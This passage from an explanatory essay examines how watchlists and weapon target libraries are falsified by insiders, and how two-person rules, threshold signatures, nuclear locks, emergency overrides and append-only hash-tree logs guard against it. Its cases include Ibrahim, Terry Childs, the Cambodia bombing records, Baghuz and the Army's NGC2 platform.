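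The judge ordered the government to correct its records because the error had spread through several agencies' databases. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security* explains that the wrong entry led officials to revoke Ibrahim's visa. Removing her name only from the no-fly list would have left the copies in place, and an official who later found one might have taken it as fresh evidence against her. The Minab case differed in that a correction failed to reach the database that mattered.

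Secrecy made the error much harder to correct. Ibrahim could not simply ask to see her entry and point out what was wrong. According to a later appeal opinion published by the US Department of Justice, she had to demand documents persistently to learn how officials had nominated her, and the government resisted "at every turn". The government conceded in 2014 that she had never been a threat. Keeping watchlists secret can be justified, since a terrorist who learned of an entry could change plans. But secrecy also harms people like Ibrahim, who are best placed to notice that an entry is wrong.

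Her case also shows that not every false entry is malicious. Ibrahim and the immigration officer's wife were both stranded abroad by an entry that nobody would explain, and the cases differed only in the intent of the people who made the entries. A dishonest agent could tick the wrong boxes deliberately and, if caught, claim to have misread the form. To disprove that claim, investigators would need other evidence, such as a personal connection or a series of similar "mistakes" that all hurt the same person's rivals.

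### How the cases came to light

| Case | What went wrong | How long it lasted | What exposed it | Evidence of deliberate falsification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | Officials and informants allegedly denounced rivals | Years | Hearings, journalists and former participants | Officials admitted killings, but the number of false denunciations is unknown |
| Burget Khan | Political rivals accused him | Until after his death | The Americans questioned the captives | Strong reporting, but no court finding |
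| Takhar | Analysts confused two men | Months of tracking; the coalition still denied it in 2011 | Outside researchers found Amin alive | None beyond local suspicion |
| Immigration officer | He added his wife to a watchlist | Three years | A security check for his promotion | Strong; his employer dismissed him |
| Athens | Hidden software tapped extra phones | About seven months | Undelivered text messages | Certain, but who did it is unproved |
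| Ibrahim | An agent ticked the wrong boxes | Over nine years | Her lawsuit | None; the court found an honest error |

Only the immigration officer's deception was discovered by a routine check, and that was a check on the officer, not the list. The discovery in Athens was luck, because better-written software would not have disrupted the text messages. Ibrahim and the families in Afghanistan depended on their own persistence, or on researchers willing to spend months on a single case. The Walker spy ring ended because of a family quarrel rather than an inventory of the keys.

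The known cases are probably not typical. Ibrahim lived to sue the government, and the immigration officer's wife was alive and stranded when the security check found her name. People who die in a raid can't challenge the intelligence, and their relatives may never learn that a list was involved. Insiders who make plausible false entries, or who remove a real enemy from a list, are also less likely to appear in the table than those who make clumsy false entries.

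An organization with two independent checks could roughly estimate how many false entries remain hidden. Suppose a yearly audit finds ten false entries and public complaints reveal eight, four of which the audit also found. The audit caught half of the entries revealed by complaints. If it also caught half of all false entries, there were 20 in total. The two checks together found 14 of them, which leaves six still on the list.

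This estimate assumes that a false entry that escapes one check is no more likely than any other to escape the second. A skilled insider would try to get an entry past both, so the true number is probably higher. The published cases don't allow even a rough calculation, because they come from different countries and decades, and nobody knows how many entries the authorities checked without finding anything.

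## Requiring several people to approve a change

The British immigration officer did not need anyone's permission to put his wife on a watchlist. If a colleague's approval had also been required, he would have had to recruit or deceive that colleague. Organizations have several such rules, and each protects a list against different people.

### Divided duties and counted signatures

Separation of duties means splitting a job so that no one person controls all of it. At the depot, the clerk who edits the gate's allowlist could not approve those edits, and someone else would keep the record of who changed what. NIST lists this rule as control AC-5 in SP 800-53, its catalog of security controls. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, the staff who administer access control should not also administer audits.

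Dual authorization requires two people for the same step. The catalog applies it to powerful commands in control AC-3(2). It also applies it to changes in a system's components and information in CM-5(4), the control that best fits a friend-or-foe list. As reproduced in myctrl.tools' *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization*, CM-5(4) requires both people to have the skill to judge whether a change correctly implements what the organization has approved. They can therefore notice if a clerk enters the wrong drone type, but they don't have to check whether smugglers actually fly the approved type.

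Tenable's *Dual Authorization* describes another control, which requires two people to approve moving or deleting audit records. Without it, an insider might need a colleague's help to change a list but could erase the evidence alone.

Threshold approval extends the idea to larger groups by requiring signatures from any *k* of *n* people. The depot could give each of five approvers a signing key, and the gun would accept a new library only if it carried at least three valid signatures. The signatures would also show which people had approved it.

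A related method splits a single key among several people. The textbook chapter *Secret Sharing* gives the example of a root key for the internet's domain name system, which any five of seven holders can rebuild. In a simplified version that needs any two of three holders, the secret is 7 and the line is y = 7 + 3x. The holders get one point each: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two points determine the line, which crosses the vertical axis at 7. One point alone doesn't reveal the secret, because a line through it could cross the axis anywhere. But whoever runs the computer that rebuilds the key could keep a copy, so separate signatures are safer for a list that changes every week.

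Either way, somebody has to maintain the approval rule. A single administrator who can lower the threshold from three approvals to one, or replace three of the five approvers, controls the list. The depot should restrict changes to the threshold and the approvers at least as strictly as changes to the entries.

### Five approvers and one patron

Suppose each of the five approvers has a 5% chance of being disloyal, independently of the others. If one signature is enough, the chance that at least one approver is disloyal is 1 − 0.95^5, or 22.6%, so five people who can each act alone are a greater risk than a single approver. If *k* signatures are required, the chance that at least *k* approvers are disloyal is the sum of C(5, j) × 0.05^j × 0.95^(5−j) for *j* from *k* to 5, where *j* is the number of disloyal approvers and C(5, j) is the number of ways to choose *j* people from five.

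The table also shows the disadvantage of a higher threshold. The last column assumes that each approver has an 80% chance of being reachable at night, again independently of the others.

| Signatures needed | Chance that enough approvers are disloyal | Approvers who can block a change together | Chance that too few are reachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 5 | 0.03% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 4 | 0.7% |
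| 3 | 0.12% | 3 | 5.8% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 2 | 26% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 1 | 67% |

If the gun starts treating ambulances as hostile at 3 a.m., somebody has to correct the library at once. The correction has to wait about one time in 17 if three of the five signers must approve it, and two times in three if all five must.

Disloyal approvers can also block a correction on purpose. When all five must sign, one of them can keep a false entry on the list forever. The chance that at least one is disloyal is 22.6%, the same as the chance of a bad change when one signature is enough. Requiring three of five signatures balances the two risks, since it takes three disloyal approvers either to force a change through or to block one.

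All these figures assume that each approver's loyalty is independent of the others'. Suppose instead that one general appointed all five approvers, that they will always follow the general, and that the general has a 5% chance of being disloyal. Each approver still has a 5% chance of being disloyal, but the chance that enough of them are disloyal to approve a harmful change is now also 5%, whether the rule requires one signature or five.

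Even a small chance that the approvers share a patron adds more risk than everything else in the calculation. If there is a 1% chance that all five belong to the same faction, and they are otherwise independent, the risk under the three-signature rule rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%. Requiring a fourth or fifth signature barely reduces that risk.

The Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties* justifies such rules on the usual ground that malicious collusion is much less likely than misconduct by one person. That is probably true of office staff who might steal money, but it is a poor assumption about a faction, whose members have already agreed to act together, or about an army in which whole regiments may follow their officers, as some did in the 1961 Algiers putsch.

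NIST recommends rotating approval duties to reduce the risk of collusion, according to myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*. Rotation can separate two colleagues who cover for each other, but it does little if every replacement comes from the same general's staff. Having different institutions appoint the approvers would help more. These could be the base, an intelligence agency and a civilian ministry, each with its own sources of information.

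### Two people and a lock

Nuclear weapons have the longest record of rules like these. The US Air Force's two-person concept requires at least two authorized people to be present during any task in a "no-lone zone" around a weapon or its critical parts. According to the Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), the purpose was to ensure that no one could carry out an unauthorized procedure alone. The Air Force's *DAFI 91-101* (2020) aims more modestly to "minimize and detect opportunities" for such a procedure.

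A second person who doesn't understand the work offers little protection, so both people must know the task's safety requirements and be able to spot a wrong act promptly. Two people with only interim certification can't form a team. During some maintenance work, two combination locks secure a door, and no member of the team may know both combinations. The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* describes missile silos where two launch keys are placed too far apart for one person to turn both in the short time allowed.

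These measures protect the weapon but not the choice of target. For safety design, the 2020 instruction treats targeting data as valid once they arrive through national command channels. If a faction at headquarters sent a false target, a loyal two-person crew would have no reason to question it.

The two-person rule also fails if both people agree to break it. A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. If a higher headquarters keeps the code, the people beside the weapon can't use it even if they all agree to.

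*On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (Iklé, 1958), a study for the research organization RAND, proposed putting locks on nuclear weapons. President John F. Kennedy ordered the locks in June 1962 for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces would use them. Bellovin (2004) lists enemy countries, terrorists, rogue American troops and allies among those the locks were supposed to stop, and says concern about allies was the original motive.

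A memorandum by Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), lists four possible aims for a weapon lock in order of technical difficulty. The easiest was to stop a single psychotic person, which existing safeguards already did at least in part. The second was to meet the legal and political requirements of American control, and the third was to prevent unauthorized use by American or allied troops during a crisis or battle. The hardest was to make a weapon useless to an organized group or foreign power that had seized it. Wiesner wrote that this would require a weapon that destroyed itself if someone tried to bypass the lock.

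One early lock used a four-digit code, and each of two custodians knew two of the digits. This is weaker than proper secret sharing, because a custodian who knows half the code has only 100 combinations left to try instead of 10,000. In the toy example, a single point on the line reveals nothing about the secret.

### Were the codes all zeros?

The armed services had opposed the locks, and Bruce Blair, a nuclear security researcher, later accused the Air Force of making one set of them useless. Blair served in the Air Force from 1972 to 1974, according to the National Park Service, partly as a launch officer responsible for ten Minuteman missiles, which were kept in silos in the United States.

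Blair (2004) wrote in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* that the Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, had quietly set their locks to eight zeros. Crews followed a launch checklist that included checking that no other digit had been dialed in. In Blair's account, the command worried less about an unauthorized launch than about a lock delaying an authorized one. Robert McNamara, who believed he had had working locks installed when he was defense secretary, told Blair he was "absolutely shocked and outraged".

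The House Armed Services Committee later asked the Pentagon whether this was true. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) quotes the reply that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman. The military also explained that crews must first enable the missile and then, in a separate process, command it to launch from two control centers, with codes that the centers do not store (quoted in the blog Commonplace Facts, 2020).

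Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's manuals. The 1973 manual has the panel's code switches at 00000000 "under normal conditions", which doesn't cover a launch. But the 1973 launch checklist has no step for entering a code. A crew member just turned a switch, which made a "secure code" available to the next panel. By March 1978, the manual had a new step requiring the crew to insert an unlock code.

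The best evidence is the Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977. It describes removing the enable code from the launch control centers to end their "independent launch capability". From then on, the code would arrive with the launch order. The centers had held the code until then, so the crews had not depended on one from outside.

The Air Force's denial may still be literally true. If the panel stored the real code internally, the eight zeros were only switch positions, not strictly a code. But Blair is very probably right on the more important point, that before 1977 a crew could enable its missiles without receiving a secret from anyone else. Launching still took two people turning keys, so this didn't let one officer start a war.

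Blair's suggestion that the command defied the president is less well supported. Kennedy's order covered weapons in NATO commands, not missiles in American silos, and the U.S. Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed a decision on locks for Minuteman until after a feasibility report.

The 1977 change came about because the Strategic Air Command wanted to save money by employing fewer crews. The remaining crews would be on duty more often, and the command wanted to let one crew member sleep during a shift. That meant relaxing the two-person rule, and the outside code made up for it. Blair adds that crews had already been sleeping on duty for years, in violation of the rule.

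Minuteman is good evidence that operators sometimes weaken locks that slow them down, though the evidence for their motive is mainly Blair's word. The new lock also did not end careless handling. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that three officers fell asleep in July 2008 while in possession of classified launch code devices, and that the Air Force punished them and disciplined six more. Blair also cites a list of nearly 1,500 reportable incidents involving Air Force nuclear weapons between 2009 and 2013, ranging from mechanical failures to deliberate violations of safety rules.

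On the other hand, the Air Force accepts a lot of work to keep the present lock. Crews change the Minuteman codes every year, which can take up to 20 hours at a site, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The timing of the work may explain the difference. Staff can plan an annual code change, but a lock that delays a launch order threatens the crew's main task. The 1977 design largely avoided that conflict by putting the code in the message the crew was waiting for anyway. A depot could do something similar by sending approvers a proposed edit with its evidence, ready to sign, so that following the rule takes less effort than getting around it.

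### Terry Childs and the keys to the kingdom

Access controls can also keep out the people who are supposed to be in charge. Terry Childs was the principal engineer of San Francisco's new city computer network, FiberWAN. Other engineers knew the administrative passwords at first, but from the spring of 2007 only Childs did, according to the California Court of Appeal's *P. v. Childs* (2013).

His manager, Herbert Tong, learned of this in May of that year, when a city department had a problem while Childs was away and nobody else could log in. Tong knew the arrangement was dangerous. But Childs was hard-working and volatile, the project was behind, and Tong feared a confrontation would slow it further. Before a long absence, Childs gave Tong a sealed envelope that supposedly contained the passwords. Tong returned it unopened to show that he had not used them, so nobody tested whether they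 worked.

Childs made himself harder to replace in the name of security. With Tong's agreement, he turned off password recovery on devices across the city. Without Tong's knowledge, he also kept the network's settings only in memory that was erased when the power went off, so the core devices would have stayed offline after a power cut until he reloaded them. He connected modems that let him enter the network without leaving a record. In 2008 he twice refused to share access, and when there was a threat of layoffs, he told a coworker that he had "the keys to the kingdom".

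On 9 July 2008, officials told Childs that he was being reassigned and asked for the passwords. He said he no longer had access, then gave them passwords that didn't work. For 12 days the network kept carrying payroll, email and law enforcement records, but nobody could administer it or cut off Childs's access. Government Technology's *Former San Francisco Network Admin Terry Childs Gets Prison Time* reports that Childs gave the passwords to the mayor, Gavin Newsom, at a meeting in jail. A jury convicted him in 2010, and the appeal court upheld his four-year sentence and an order to pay the city more than $1.4 million.

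Childs argued that the city's technology department was careless about security. Courthouse News' *Man Behind S.F. System Lockout Deemed Guilty* quotes a somewhat sympathetic juror, also a network engineer, as saying, "Management did everything they possibly could wrong." The court record largely supports this, since Tong had known for over a year that Childs had sole access.

A sole custodian of a friend-or-foe list could do the same harm as Childs with less chance of discovery. The gate would keep opening for everyone on the allowlist, and the staff would not learn that they couldn't cancel a badge until they needed to. Training a second administrator would keep one person from locking everyone else out, but either administrator could still make any change alone. Solving both problems takes at least three people, with any two required to approve a change, so that no one person can force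 a change through or block one. Even this rule would not have restrained Childs if he had also administered the software that counted the approvals.

### Breaking the rule in an emergency

Suppose drones of a new type attack the depot at night. The gun holds fire on unknown objects by default, so somebody must add the type to the library, but only one approver answers the phone. If the software requires three signatures, the depot may burn before the guard reaches the other two approvers. A weapon therefore needs some way for fewer people to approve a change immediately.

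Nuclear planners faced an extreme version of this problem. Blair (2014), reviewing the journalist Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents, describes declassified studies which concluded that a few Soviet weapons could kill the American leadership and destroy its means of sending launch orders. Successive presidents gave senior commanders conditional authority to launch. This reduced the risk that nobody would be left to give the order, but it increased the number of people who could.

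An override can undo the whole rule. Wiesner noted in 1962 that officials could release a lock's combination to the American custodian in the field and "revert to the state of readiness and control that exists today", meaning before the locks were installed. At the depot, if any one of the five approvers can use the override alone, the chance that somebody disloyal can change the list goes back to 22.6%, however many signatures the normal procedure requires. A disloyal approver would only have to wait for an emergency or invent one.

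Two-person rules differ in how broad an exception they allow. An earlier wording of NIST's control, preserved in Tenable's *AC 3(2)*, did not require dual authorization when public safety demanded an immediate response. Under the newer wording, the exemption is no longer automatic, and organizations should consider the risk of requiring two people in such cases. The Air Force permits departures from its two-person rule only in an emergency that immediately threatens people's safety or the security of a weapon or critical component, and staff must report them. Exercises of war plans don't qualify for this exception. If they did, crews could skip the second person in every exercise and would soon get used to working without one.

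The depot could let the guard add the new drone type without other approvals but make the addition expire after four hours. The gun would then return to the last version of the list with three signatures, and extending the change would also require three. The software would immediately notify all five approvers and an office outside the base. Within a few days, people who had no part in the decision would review it using an append-only log.

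Expiry stops a temporary exception from becoming permanent, but it can't undo a missile launch, and a disloyal guard may need only a few minutes. Notifying others helps if one of them can still intervene, but an attacker may have cut the depot's communications. If the gun accepts an override only after the outside office confirms the notice, an honest guard can't use the override during an attack that cuts the line. Letting the gun accept it without confirmation avoids that problem, but a dishonest guard could then hide an override by cutting the line. Later review mainly deters people who expect to face it, and members of a faction that expects to win may not.

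Limiting what the override can change may therefore do more good than limiting how long it lasts. One guard could be allowed to stop the gun or add a single drone type, but not to switch the default to "hostile" or remove the clinic from the places the gun may not fire toward. Even the power to stop the gun is risky, since a traitor could use it just before an attack. For a gun beside a public road in peacetime, that is probably the better risk to take.

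Supervisors should also count how often people use the override. Two uses a year are consistent with real emergencies. If guards use it three times a week, they have found the normal procedure too slow, and in practice the depot has a one-signature rule. A duty rota that always keeps three approvers available might make them easier to reach at night, which punishing the guards would not do.

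## Recording changes so that outsiders can check them

If a guard uses the depot's emergency override at two in the morning, the people who review it later need to know exactly what the guard changed. A useful entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who | Guard 12, signing with a personal key |
| When | 02:14 on 3 June; entry number 5,118 |
| What | Drone type 88 in the gun's library |
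| Old value | Not listed; hold fire |
| New value | Hostile until 06:14 |
| Authority | Emergency override; no second approval |
| Received by | Gun and north radar at 02:15; patrol truck not yet |

If four guards share one login, a log entry can only narrow the suspects to four. Recording the old value lets someone undo the change and judge its size, because a firing threshold of 70 looks harmless unless the reader knows it was 90 the day before. Recording the recipients would have mattered at Kunduz, where the no-strike list was correct but the gunship didn't have it. For a trained model, the entry should identify the exact weights file and give the error rates measured in testing.

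### Eight entries and one number

An append-only log protects these entries with hashes. A hash is a short number that a computer calculates from data, and changing even one character produces a completely different hash. A hash tree combines the hashes of all the entries into a single number, the root.

In a toy version, the depot's log has eight entries, and every hash has two digits. To combine two neighboring hashes, the software adds the left one to three times the right one and keeps the last two digits. Entries 3 and 4 have the hashes 85 and 30. Since 85 + 90 = 175, their combined hash is 75. The software combines the eight hashes into four, the four into two, and the two into the root.

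| Level | Original log | After someone alters entry 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Entries 1 to 8 | 12, 47, 85, 30, 64, 9, 51, 76 | 12, 47, **17**, 30, 64, 9, 51, 76 |
| Pairs | 53, 75, 91, 79 | 53, **7**, 91, 79 |
| Groups of four | 78, 28 | **74**, 28 |
| Root | 62 | **58** |

Every evening the depot sends the root to an inspector in another city, and on this day the inspector writes down 62. A month later, Maria's lawyer wants to know whether entry 3, which canceled Maria's badge, was in the log that day. The depot sends the lawyer the entry and three hashes: 30 for entry 4, 53 for entries 1 and 2, and 28 for entries 5 to 8. The lawyer calculates the entry's own hash, 85, and combines it with 30 to get 75. Then 53 and 75 give 78, and 78 and 28 give 62. This matches the inspector's number, so the entry was in the log, and the lawyer did not have to read the other seven entries.

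The proof needs three hashes because the log has eight entries, and eight is 2^3. A log with about a million entries (2^20) would need only 20. If a clerk rewrites entry 3, its hash becomes 17 and the root becomes 58, which doesn't match the original root of 62. The inspector can also check that entries have only been added to the log. If the root was 78 when the log had four entries, the depot can send 28, the combined hash of the next four. Combining 78 and 28 gives 62 only if the first four entries are unchanged.

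The toy hash is too weak for real use because it has only 100 possible values. A clerk who tried about a hundred wordings would probably find a false entry that also hashed to 85. A modern hash has around 2^256 possible values, which makes that search hopeless. Web browsers already rely on logs of this kind to check the certificates that identify websites.

### What the log can miss

The proof shows that someone recorded a change, but not that the change was justified. A perfect log of the Minab target would have listed every review of the site without revealing that the building was a school.

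Someone could also change the library without logging it, like the hidden wiretaps in Athens. To detect this, the depot could have the gun calculate a hash of the library it is using, then compare that hash with the latest log entry. But anyone who controls the gun's software could program it to report the expected hash. An inspector should therefore sometimes copy the library directly from the gun's memory, or fly a known drone past the unloaded gun and check how it labels the drone.

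Finally, a witness whom the log's editors don't control has to keep a copy of the root. If the clerk's friends keep the only copy, they can alter entry 3, recalculate the three numbers above it and replace 62 with 58, and everything will still match. A dishonest depot could also keep two logs and send 62 to the inspector and 58 to the ministry, so witnesses have to compare their numbers.

### Weapons that reconnect late

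Suppose the depot's patrol truck carries its own launcher and loses contact for 72 hours. During that time, its crew adds a drone type to the library and shoots down a drone. The only copy of the log is on the truck, so a crew with full control of the truck's computer can rewrite every entry made since the last root that a witness received.

A root is only 32 bytes, so a radio link too weak to carry a new library may still carry a root. If the truck sends one every hour, the crew has at most an hour to rewrite an entry unnoticed. If the truck has no link, it can exchange roots with other trucks it meets, and its crew would then need those trucks' crews to help hide a rewrite. Investigators should be careful about what they conclude from a log that never arrives, because the truck may have burned.

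Late edits can also conflict. At 13:55, the truck's crew lists a drone type as hostile, but the truck's clock is ten minutes fast and records 14:05. At 14:00, headquarters lists the same type as friendly. If the software keeps the edit with the later recorded time, the crew's older edit replaces the one from headquarters when the truck reconnects. It would be safer to keep both entries, treat the type as unknown and ask a person to decide.

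### A command platform without a log

The U.S. Army's recent prototype of its Next Generation Command and Control platform (NGC2) lacked even the most basic record. NGC2 connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Soldiers' tablets show where friendly forces are, so part of NGC2 is a friend-or-foe list. Anduril won a $100 million contract to build the prototype with partners including the data analytics company Palantir.

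On 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorizing Anduril and Palantir's prototype battlefield communication system, wrote in an internal memo that the Army should treat it as "very high risk". BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*, which carries Reuters' reporting, says that any authorized user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance or need, and that the system kept no log of what users did. The Army also could not verify that the software was secure. Some applications from other companies had not gone through an Army security assessment. One had 25 serious vulnerabilities, and three more each had over 200 that still needed to be assessed.

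*Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* (Collins, 2025) reports that Chiulli named insiders first among the threats, ahead of outside attackers and accidental leaks. In *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, Pomerleau quotes Chiulli's complaint about "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight". Later that month, Anduril reported on its website that soldiers had used the prototype to fire 26 live howitzer missions in an exercise.

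Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that normal development had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir said that "no vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform", but that covers only its own product, while Chiulli's complaints were about access and logging across the whole system. Leonel Garciga, then the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said that the review had helped the Army find and reduce the risks. It is reasonable to expect faults in an early prototype, and such a review is meant to find them. Chiulli's warning doesn't seem to have harmed him, since the U.S. Army has listed him as acting chief information officer.

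The Army's public account of security in 2026 deals mostly with software. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* reports that NGC2 now combines more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, and that each application goes through code scans and a risk assessment before soldiers use it. During recent testing, monitoring tools detected one application behaving oddly and automatically isolated it. U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) describes a May exercise in which a division used the platform under cyber and electronic attack.

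These measures largely address the complaint about unverified software, but it is still unclear whether every user's edits now go into a log that the user's own unit can't alter. Commanders also had the tablets redesigned so that soldiers log in once instead of repeatedly typing long passwords in combat gloves. This is sensible, but if someone else picks up an unlocked tablet, a log may attribute that person's edits to the tablet's owner. The Army says that other security controls keep running in the background.

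The platform is spreading quickly. In October 2026, the Army gave Anduril a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years, starting with a corps that operates across the Pacific (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*). Anduril expects those units to work through "disrupted and intermittent communications", so they will routinely synchronize late. Some soldiers lost access to parts of the platform during tests that summer. The commander in charge of fielding the system said the pace now depends on funding (Ceder, 2026, *Timing to roll out US Army's NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*).

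### Too few testers

Outside testers might notice a missing log before a weapon reaches the troops, but they now examine only a small share of the fastest programs. GAO reported on 30 June 2026 that the Pentagon's operational testing office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 active efforts on one fast-track route. The office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to widen this oversight. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) quotes the finding that, after staff cuts, weapons reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls" in effectiveness, suitability and survivability.

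GAO's finding covers far more than cybersecurity and doesn't show that any particular weapon lacks a log. But an unrecorded fault is especially dangerous to a crew, as it was on the Gettysburg, where the sailors on watch didn't know that their IFF was unreliable.

The underlying weaknesses are old. In 2015, the same testing office warned again about vulnerabilities in an earlier Army battlefield network and noted a risk to the entire defense network because so many systems were connected. Fortune (2016) reported that the public reports did not disclose the specific vulnerabilities. This secrecy keeps useful details from attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether anyone has fixed the problem. Defense leaders were still working to secure old hardware in December 2026, according to *Pentagon turns cybersecurity focus to weapons systems, operational technology* (Bernstein,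 2026).

### The secret bombing of Cambodia

A log that nobody can alter is of little use if commanders order their staff to make false entries. Between March 1969 and May 1970, American B-52 bombers flew 3,875 sorties against North Vietnamese and Viet Cong bases in officially neutral Cambodia. President Richard Nixon insisted on secrecy, and the military kept two sets of records.

The official Air Force history *Air War over South Vietnam* describes the procedure. For each raid, General Creighton Abrams, the American commander in Vietnam, sent two requests. One went through normal channels and proposed a target in South Vietnam near the border. The other went over a special link and proposed the real target in Cambodia. The bombers took off under the name and time of the South Vietnamese mission, passed near that target and flew on across the border. In each plane, only the pilot and navigator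 knew for certain that they had left South Vietnam.

Radar crews on the ground told the bomber crews when to drop their bombs. Major Hal Knight supervised the radar crews at Bien Hoa. Before each raid, a courier brought Knight the real targets in a plain envelope. Afterward, Knight burned every piece of paper that showed where the bombs had fallen and filled in the report with the coordinates in South Vietnam, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Shadow War in Cambodia* (2017).

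The routine reports still gave the hours flown, fuel burned and bombs dropped, because supply staff needed those figures. The false targets were close to the real ones, so an auditor who compared the fuel with the distance would probably have found nothing odd. The radar teams that watched the border could have contradicted Knight's reports, but they did not record the crossings. Air Force statistics placed all these sorties in South Vietnam, and about one in five of the B-52 sorties recorded as strikes on South Vietnam had actually hit Cambodia.

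A hash tree would have preserved Knight's false reports without exposing them, because he was authorized to write them, followed instructions and had no need to alter them later. A recorder that copied the coordinates straight from the radar computer would have been more useful, but the officers who arranged the burning could have had it switched off. An outside witness would then at least have noticed that the recordings stopped on certain nights.

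Knight eventually exposed the scheme. His objections to the false reports had led to two bad performance ratings, and he left the Air Force after missing a promotion. In December 1972, he wrote to a senator. The following March, the Senate Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon for its records of air operations in Cambodia, and the Pentagon's report omitted every B-52 raid before May 1970. In July 1973, a general privately confirmed the raids to the committee, the defense secretary acknowledged them, and Knight testified. He had helped falsify the records of at least two dozen missions, according to American Heritage.

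Nobody at the top accepted responsibility for the falsification. Melvin Laird, the defense secretary during the raids, said he had approved a separate reporting procedure but not false records. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, said the White House had neither ordered nor known of any falsification. General Earle Wheeler, who had chaired the Joint Chiefs, argued there was no "intent to deceive", because key people in the chain of command knew the truth. Accurate reports did go through secure channels, but the Secretary of the Air Force did not know the truth, and the Senate committee received a false account four years later.

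If each false report had needed to cite the order behind it, these denials would have been much harder to make. A similar dispute has lasted even longer. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Air Force removed General John Lavelle from command in 1972, saying that he had directed unauthorized bombing of North Vietnam in 28 instances and that false reports had concealed it. An NDU Press article published 54 years later (2026) uses documents and tapes that had since become available to argue that Lavelle neither broke the rules nor falsified reports. Investigators should be able to find out who authorized an action without waiting decades for such evidence.

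### The strike log at Baghuz

On 18 March 2019, during the last battle against the Islamic State in Syria, an American jet dropped three bombs on a crowded camp at Baghuz. Military personnel in Qatar watching live video from a high-definition drone had seen a large group of women and children there. The US military later acknowledged that the strike had killed 80 people. It counted 16 fighters and four civilians, and said it could not determine the status of the other 60.

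Task Force 9, a secretive special operations unit, had called in the strike, which was recorded in the strike log as self-defense. According to the New York Times' *How the US hid an airstrike that killed dozens of civilians* (2021), this label let the unit skip the analysts and lawyers who normally checked a target, and by late 2018 the unit was using it for about 80% of the strikes it called in.

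Dean Korsak, an Air Force lawyer in Qatar, ordered the units involved to preserve their video and other evidence. He also reported concerns that the task force was adding details to the strike log to justify the attack. Two years later, in an email to the Senate Armed Services Committee quoted by The New York Times, he alleged that a unit had intentionally made false log entries, "clearly seeking to cover up the incidents".

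Gene Tate, who examined the case for the Pentagon's inspector general, found other problems with the records. He could not locate the video from the drone the task force had used. He also received two versions of the task force's casualty report. In one, a task force lawyer and an operations officer had written that the strike might have violated the law of war. That opinion was missing from the other version, which came from Central Command.

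The defense secretary then appointed Army general Michael Garrett to review the case. Garrett's team examined 124 documents, 25 reports and 29 hours of video. In U.S. Army Forces Command's *Executive Summary* (2022), Garrett concluded that the commander who authorized the strike had broken no rules, had repeatedly received confirmation that no civilians were in the area, and had relied on data that was "not fully accurate". He found many delays and failures in reporting but no evidence that anyone had meant to hide anything.

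Garrett had far more of the evidence than any journalist, so this conclusion deserves weight. But his public summary doesn't mention the strike log or the two versions of the casualty report. In it, he rejects some allegations as based on "inaccurate or false information" but doesn't say which ones. Human Rights Watch (2022) criticized the review and noted that the Pentagon had not released the full report. Center for Civilians in Conflict's *CIVIC asks Pentagon to release full findings of probe* (2022) urged the Pentagon to publish it. The claim that someone falsified the log is therefore unproven, and outsiders can't examine the reasons for dismissing it.

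An append-only log could have settled part of this dispute. If an outside witness had received one root just before the strike and another an hour later, investigators could have seen whether anyone added a justification in between. A log of the casualty report's versions would have shown who removed the legal opinion and when. But it would not have shown whether the men in the video were attacking anyone. Basic facts were also uncertain, as Central Command first told the public that the jet had dropped one 500-pound bomb and two 2,000-pound bombs, then corrected this to three 500-pound bombs (Just Security, *Centcom’s Full Statement on Baghuz Strike*, 2021).

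Unfinished paperwork can mislead outsiders even when no superior orders a false record. The headquarters in Baghdad never finished closing the Baghuz case, and Central Command didn't remind it to. Because the case stayed open, the deaths did not appear in the annual reports to Congress. Central Command's spokesman called this "an administrative oversight", which may well be true. An outside office with a list of all open cases and their deadlines could have asked about this one in 2019.

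### Who should hold the copy

Commanders need a copy of the log to correct mistakes quickly, and they would learn almost nothing new from it, but they shouldn't hold the only copy. In Cambodia, commanders made false records part of their plan, and at Baghuz, only the unit that had called in the strike assessed it immediately afterward.

An inspector general can read secret entries without letting them leave the defense department. That keeps the risk of leaks low, but the inspector works within the organization under investigation. Tate says his supervisors failed to act on the Baghuz findings, the office's final report omitted the strike, and he lost his job after criticizing them. A spokesperson for the office disputes his account and says it alerted Central Command soon after the first complaint.

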